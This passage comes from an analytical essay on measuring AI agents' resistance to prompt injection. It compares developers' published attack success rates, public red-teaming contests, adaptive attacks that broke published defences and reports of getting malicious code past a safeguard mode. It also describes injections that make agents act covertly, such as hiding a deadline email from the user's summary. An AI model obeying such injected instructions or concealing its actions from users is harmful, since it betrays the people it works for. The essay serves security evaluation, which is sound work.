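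| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 10 | Apparently the same as for Opus 4.8 | 129 |

(The February row is for the model without extended thinking. The last two rows are for models with it.)

The safeguards also changed. The Opus 5 card uses auto mode, which Anthropic calls its strongest set of safeguards. One part checks tool responses for injections before the model acts on them, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 5 of the 129 scenarios with the earlier safeguards and in 1 with auto mode.

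### No successes in 129 scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal but noted that the result depends on auto mode.

Some risk can remain even when a test records no successful attacks. If attackers could break a share q of all scenarios like these, the chance of seeing no success in 129 would be (1 − q)¹²⁹. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a true rate of up to 2.3%. Using the 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would lower the limit to 0.23%, but that calculation assumes the ten attempts at each scenario are independent.

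Anthropic tells users on the extension's help page that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its own testing with current protections. The Opus 5 card reports one success in 1,290 attempts for Opus 4.8 in auto mode, which is just under 0.08%. If the help page refers to that result, the rate per scenario is 1 in 129, or 0.8%, which is ten times the rate per attempt.

The 2.3% also holds only if the attacker stays the same, and stronger attackers have succeeded where earlier ones never did. In November 2025, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, never succeeded against Opus 4.5 when the model operated a computer with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version. Against the same model in the same setting, it succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts and in 11 of 14 scenarios within 200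 attempts.

Something similar happened in coding. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6, with or without safeguards. Gray Swan and Anthropic then trained a new attacker against Opus 4.6 and other existing models. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 60.0% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic deserves credit for replacing tests that its models pass and for publishing the worse results. But this history suggests that a success rate of zero reflects the limits of the attacker used in the test.

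An attack labelled "adaptive" in a table also may not have been adapted to the model being tested. For Opus 5's coding test, Shade learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. In the computer test, Shade could optimise directly on the test cases, and it succeeded in only 1 of 14 scenarios. The Opus 4.8 card included a week-long contest in which people attacked that model directly for prize money. Anthropic was still preparing the equivalent for Opus 5 when it published the Opus 5 card.

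### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's system cards report the share of attacks that the model resists, so a higher score is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 for injections in connected services. Three earlier versions of ChatGPT's faster model scored 0.998 or 1.000.

These are known attacks, which a model may already have trained on. The card doesn't give the number of attacks or how many times OpenAI tried each one. A score of 0.998 could mean one successful attack in 500 attempts or ten in 5,000, and readers can't calculate a margin of error for a perfect score without the number of attempts. The card mentions stronger attacks on search and function calls but doesn't give separate scores for them. Because every model scores at or near the maximum, the test can show a serious regression but not further progress.

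Scores near 1 can also make a large change look small. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. The attack success rate therefore rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteen times as many successful attacks.

OpenAI's 3.7% matches Opus 5's rate in the browser test, but the two models aren't equally resistant. OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of agent work, while Anthropic used attacks that professionals had developed against a Claude model. VentureBeat warned against a similar comparison between GPT-5.5's 0.963 and Opus 4.8's 31.5%.

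The Opus 5 card does put the two companies' models through one test, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. It uses 1,130 attacks from 28 scenarios, which people found in a competition and which tended to work on more than one model. The figures are the chances that an attacker succeeds, in per cent:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
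| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |

According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of 20.8% within 15 attempts, so GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than its predecessor. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of the models from other companies, at 16.5%.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, and it helped create the benchmark with other developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed. However, Anthropic ran its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour its competitors. A tenfold gap is also hard to explain by details of the method.

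Sol's perfect score and its 20% failure rate can both be accurate. OpenAI got the perfect score by testing a later version of the model, after updating ChatGPT, against attacks the company already knew. The 20% fits better with OpenAI's research evaluation of GPT-5.6, where the model also often failed against strong attacks held out from training.

### How much risk is acceptable

The argument over residual risk began with the 11.2% attack success rate that Anthropic published in August 2025. Willison credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. But *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that he considered a rate that high unacceptable for an agent.

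The rates have since fallen a long way, and Willison now thinks that the training works to some extent. But his main objection, that attackers choose which injection to use and can keep using one that works, doesn't depend on the exact rate. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and one in a thousand obeys, the attacker has hijacked 100 of them.

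If David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is right that prompt injection may never go away entirely, the attack success rate will stay above zero, and a company that deploys an agent has to assume that some injections will succeed.

The developers agree with much of this. When it published the November chart, Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution either. The developers disagree with the critics about how much risk the published percentages imply.

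In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic says that its computer-use test has simple scenarios in which the model always encounters the injection, so success rates in ordinary use would probably be lower.

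This is a good reply to worries about an attacker who targets one company, but it is weaker against one who targets everybody. That attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on a private copy for weeks and then publish the injection that works best. Each victim's agent reads it once, so the victim has no repeated attempts to notice. The attacker still can't see the victims' tasks or files, which should lower the success rate, but tests in simulated environments can't show by how much.

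Anthropic also replies that asking people to approve an agent's actions doesn't work well either. In a study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and at one point a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request for permission. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of such actions. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, since people get tired and click "OK", but he notes that it would have let the other 11% through.

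Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacks covered 72 scenarios, so by the same calculation as before, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% of scenarios. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as a routine step in setting up a software package. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger reported a way to get malicious code past auto mode.

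Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends mostly on what the agent can do. At 1.4%, an agent that can read email but can't send anything out would sometimes write a misleading summary. An agent that can also open files and send mail would leak about 14 tax returns for every thousand planted emails it reads.

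## Testing the claims from outside

Developers run or commission most of the tests behind the rates they publish, so independent tests of the same systems are important. Anyone can subscribe to a browser agent, plant an instruction in an email and see what the agent does. Researchers can usually pay to use the model through an API (a programming interface) and build their own agent around it. But they can't get the injection attacks the model trained on, a version of the model without that training or, in OpenAI's case, the attacker model that wrote many of the attacks.

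### Three claims and the access they need

A developer can claim that its product resists injections, that the model inside the product does, or that training made the model resistant. Checking each claim requires a different kind of access.

| Claim | What a tester needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The product resists injections | The product as customers use it | Anyone with an account |
| The model resists injections | The model with all safeguards off | API customers, if the provider runs no filters of its own |
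| The training made the model resistant | Two copies of the model that differ only in their injection training | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

If a browser agent reads the planted email and leaves the tax return alone, a customer can't tell whether the model ignored the instruction or a classifier caught it. Comparing two versions of the product doesn't help much if both the model and the safeguards changed between them, as CyberScoop reports they did in OpenAI's Atlas update.

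An API brings the tester closer to the model, but filters can operate there too. The tests in *Learning to Inject* reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a reseller that added a filtering layer from Amazon. The trained attacker, AutoInject, succeeded in only 12.59% of cases, probably in part because of the filter. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that they asked vendors to switch off filters that ran by default. A tester without the vendor's help can't get a filter switched off and may not know that it exists.

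Researchers can test the third claim by training their own copies of an open model, as PIPETTE, CoER and SecPO did. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.6, so the independent evidence on those models bears on the first two claims and only indirectly on the third.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan has run several large contests in which members of the public attack agents for prize money. In the first, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants got every model to carry out every forbidden behaviour. Injections in third-party data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that users typed directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sponsored the contest along with OpenAI, Anthropic,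 Google DeepMind and others, and prizes totalled $171,800.

A second competition, late in 2025, covered only injections. It had a $40,000 prize pool, and 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Each contestant wrote text for one insertion point, such as an email or a code comment. The injection had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and omit it from its summary for the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

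Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These rates understate how often the agents obeyed, because attacks that the agent mentioned to the user didn't count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those attacks stayed hidden. Fewer than a quarter stayed hidden with Opus 4.5, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Counting all harmful actions, hidden or not, narrows the gap between the two models from seventeenfold to about eightfold.

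The 27.1% from the spring is a share of sessions, each of which could contain many attempts, so it isn't comparable with the second competition's overall rate of 3.2% of attempts. Across all kinds of attack, the first competition's success rate was 12.7% of sessions but about 3.4% of attempts. The second competition also had different scenarios and models, and an extra rule about hiding the attack, so the two figures don't show that agents became much safer in half a year. Contestants in the second competition could try an attack and see the result before asking for a verdict. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 verdicts they asked for.

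Dziemian and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of help. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the insertion point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off. However, each attack had only one turn to work. Successes against each model also accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so more time would probably have produced more of them.

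The developers were involved in the competition. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, several companies helped with the scenarios, and their employees are among the paper's co-authors. Anthropic's models came out best. The developers' involvement probably didn't distort the ranking much, because each contestant saw the models under random false names and had a strong incentive to break whichever was easiest. But the choice of scenarios could still have favoured some models.

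The results are also weak evidence about whether training causes resistance. If general ability explained resistance, the most capable models should have been the hardest to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its ability. That is plausible, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of ability. Injection training is also only one part of a "recipe", which includes everything a company does to its models. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had received injection training, was in the contest too, and belonged to the generally weaker group of open models.

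The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the injection contest up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty for injections against production agents, meaning the model together with the software customers use. Reflection is co-sponsoring that contest and has entered its own model. The bounty would test the product claim, which the earlier contest deliberately excluded by switching the filters off.

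Repeating the contest with new scenarios matters because developers learn from the old ones. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. The company can use these attacks to improve its next model.

### Attackers who study the defence

Papers on defences usually test them against attacks, but researchers have little reason to spend months breaking their own work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it and setting no tight limit on computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

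Two of the 12 defences were methods of training models against injections. Nasr and colleagues broke one of them, StruQ, in every case they tried. Against the other, Meta-SecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but their own attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Defences outside the model's weights did no better. For Spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model recognise it, the attack success rate rose from about 1% to over 95%. Adding a detector didn't keep the attacks out either, though Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

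The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and one of the detectors they broke, Model Armor, belongs to Google, so they have no obvious commercial motive to exaggerate. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

Over 500 people took part in a contest against some of the same defences. As a group, they succeeded in 100% of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A success by any one participant counted for the whole group, so the result doesn't show that a typical human attacker is better than the program. GPT-Red later beat the human attackers in OpenAI's rerun of the 2025 injection competition, which suggests that the balance may have changed. A careful tester would use both human attackers and automated attacks.

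AutoInject's published success rate of 21.88% against Meta-SecAlign-70B comes from 32 combinations of a user task and an attack goal, so it represents 7 successes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 39%. Five of the six fixed templates never succeeded on the same 32 combinations, and the sixth succeeded once. These combinations were the hardest in AgentDojo by the benchmark's own ordering, so they are a poor guide to the average success rate.

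Published attack success rates against Meta-SecAlign are 2%, 22% and 96%, and the attackers' resources account for much of the difference. AutoInject, which reached 22%, could query the agent 260 times for each combination and used a small model to write its attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who reached 96%, allowed 800 queries, used a far larger model, and let the attacker read everything the agent wrote. When AutoInject's developers rebuilt Nasr and colleagues' search with their own smaller model and budget, it succeeded 13.9% of the time against another model, GPT-5-nano, compared with 36.57% for AutoInject. Neither 22% nor 96% is the true rate, because each depends on the attacker's effort. A buyer would want to know how much effort each attack took, but Nasr and colleagues deliberately left that question out because they wanted to know only whether a defence could be broken.

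Their results are strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's approach with GPT-Red, where the attacker kept learning as the defenders improved. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training produced real robustness only when it optimised the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used. Self-play and CoDeL's repeated search both optimise attacks in this way. Such training might therefore hold up better than Meta-SecAlign did, and SecPO's results with stronger training injections also suggest this. But nobody has yet published an attack of this kind on GPT-5.6 with as much effort behind it.

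### Attacks on finished products

Security companies test the products that customers use. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* shows that an injection in an email could lead Anthropic's browser extension to run an attacker's code, but it gives no success rate or number of trials. One success would refute a claim that the product is immune, but Anthropic has never claimed that. It matters a great deal to customers whether the attack works once in two attempts or once in two thousand, and a demonstration can't show which. Firms like Zenity also have a commercial interest in showing that agents are dangerous, and they naturally publish the attacks that work.

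However, product tests can find weaknesses that a simulated mailbox doesn't contain. CyberScoop reports that researchers found software flaws in one of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI's engineers at first considered "useless" to an attacker because of the existing safeguards. The researchers then combined the flaws with a hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent with a 50% success rate. They could also impersonate that user on other websites where the user had logged in. An agent trained on GPT-Red's edited emails hasn't practised against this kind of attack, because the training environments are built on the assumption that the tools themselves work properly.

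### Government evaluators

A test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows why attacks have to fit the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and testers from UK AISI developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then measured the results on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments, although nobody had adapted them to those environments.

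The testers held out some tasks, so the 81% can't come from fitting an attack to one lucky example. They also needed no secret access. Their work came before Anthropic first announced reinforcement learning against injections, so it can't show how recent Claude models would perform.

CAISI also repeated the attacks 25 times for each of five goals. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%, and it rose no higher because some goals were much harder than others. The goals also ranged in harm from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, a difference that an average doesn't show.

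Governments have since worked more closely with developers. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it helped analyze the 2025 injection contest and will receive data from it. It also cites its own earlier evaluation, in which DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. An American agency has an obvious interest in that finding, but the contest gives it some support, since contestants broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they tried it on. They did the same to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model's country of origin is not a good predictor of how easily it can be hijacked.

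None of these tests included a copy of the model without its injection training. CAISI and UK AISI could probably get such a copy more easily than a university could, because they already test unreleased or partly hidden systems under agreements with the companies.

### A procedure for checking the claim about training

A developer and an independent tester could settle the third claim for one model if they divided the work as follows.

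1. The developer trains two copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks for the same number of updates, one with injections and one without. (Both need the practice, since ordinary practice alone raised utility under attack in AdvSim2Real.) The developer labels the copies A and B and doesn't tell the tester which is which.

2. The tester chooses the attacks. As CAISI did, the tester develops them on some scenarios and measures them on others, adapting them to each copy with equal effort. The developer hands over the training attacks so that the tester can remove scenarios that resemble them too closely. If GPT-Red is one of the attackers, its results should appear separately, since the model may have learned to recognise its habits.

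3. Before starting, the tester states the attack budget, including the number of queries per scenario, the hours of human work, the computing power, and what the attacker may see. The results should give the success rate after one attempt, ten attempts and the full budget.

4. The tester attacks each copy with safeguards off and then on. The first comparison shows what the training did to the model. The second shows how much of that benefit a customer would notice once classifiers and confirmation prompts are in place.

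5. The tester mixes in harmless tasks that resemble attacks. For instance, the user might ask the agent to do whatever the accountant's latest email requires, and the email asks for the tax return. An agent that refuses has failed the task. Requests for confirmation need a category of their own. AutoInject's developers found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before it acted, which AgentDojo has no way to handle, although many users would welcome the question when money is involved.

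6. Some of the injections go into tool descriptions, which GPT-Red's environments leave out. The tester also includes legitimate descriptions that ask for unusual steps.

7. The tester publishes the failures along with the averages, broken down by scenario and attack goal. The report should include the rollouts in which an agent gave up, and people should read a sample of the ones that an automated judge marked as safe.

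The training worked if the trained copy has a much lower attack success rate against unfamiliar attackers and does the harmless tasks about as well as the other copy. A lower attack success rate with many more refusals would suggest that the agent had mostly learned to stop.

### How many scenarios the test needs

Such a test can easily be too small. Suppose attacks succeed against the untrained copy in 4% of scenarios and against the trained copy in 2%, so that training has halved the risk. The number of independent trials needed for each copy is

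n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ = 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The calculation is

n = 2.80² × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

so the tester needs about 1,140 trials on each copy, or 2,280 in all. Halving a low rate is harder to detect than halving a high one:

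| Rate without the training | Rate with it | Trials needed per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,700 |

Anthropic's browser test has 129 scenarios, so attack success rates of 4% and 2% would mean that attacks succeeded in about five scenarios and about three. Chance could easily produce that difference. AgentDojo has 949 combinations of user task and attack goal, but they aren't independent because they share only 97 user tasks.

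Repeating attacks on the same scenario is a poor substitute for more scenarios. With m attempts at each, the tester has to multiply the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, ten attempts per scenario multiply the requirement by 3.7, to about 4,200 attempts in 420 scenarios. A hundred attempts per scenario multiply it by 30.7, to 35,000 attempts in 350 scenarios. The tester would do more than eight times the work and save only 70 scenarios.

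Published margins of error often don't account for attempts that share a scenario. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is calculated as if every attempt were independent, but they came from at most 18 scenarios. A new set of 18 scenarios could produce a rate well outside the interval.

Testing both copies on the same scenarios can greatly reduce the number needed. Only the scenarios in which the two copies behave differently provide information about the effect of the training. In the best case, every scenario that breaks the trained copy also breaks the untrained one. About 390 scenarios would then be enough, with only the untrained copy failing in around eight of them. If the two copies' failures are independent, the tester still needs 1,140.

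Running either number of scenarios is feasible. AutoInject used its 260 queries on one scenario in about an hour and a half on a single graphics card. At that rate, attacking both copies in 390 scenarios would take at most about 1,170 hours, or five days on ten cards, and 1,140 scenarios would take about two weeks on the same ten cards. Writing that many different scenarios would probably cost more, though Google's system for building simulated websites suggests that software could do much of it.

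### What to publish and what to share in confidence

Publishing everything from such a test would also help criminals. The risk is greatest for the attacks that researchers would most like to see, because an attack that beats the best defended agent is likely to beat most of the others too. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks from the competition on other models, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

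Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model, along with the software for running the scenarios. Governments receive the full data, and other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the complete set. After the first competition, Gray Swan planned to keep a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks.

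Other researchers have published more. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their findings would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defences that only look robust. AutoInject's developers released their code. They acknowledge that AutoInject makes attacks easier, since it needs only a small model and the ability to query the target, but a test with templates alone would have missed nearly everything they found in Meta-SecAlign. Both arguments are convincing reasons to publish results and methods of measurement, but less convincing reasons to publish working attacks on current products, since a buyer can compare success rates without them. A tester could publish the scenarios, the budget and every count immediately, and hold back the attacks' wording until the developer has had time to respond.

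Confidential access would solve much of the remaining problem. CAISI or UK AISI could receive the two copies, the training attacks and GPT-Red, run the procedure above, and publish only the numbers. There are partial precedents. VentureBeat reports that UK AISI had access to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says that the institute has an ongoing arrangement to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Giving evaluators a second copy of a model would go further than either arrangement, but it would reveal less to the public than publishing a single exploit.

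With that access, an evaluator could tell whether the injection training lowered the attacks' success rate, by roughly how much, and how much it worsened the model's performance on ordinary work. It could also check whether the attacks a developer describes as held out were new to the model, which nobody outside the company can do at present. The public would have to trust the evaluator's account, and the two institutes are partners of the developers they would be checking. Publishing the plan before the test and the results for every scenario afterwards would make that trust easier to justify.
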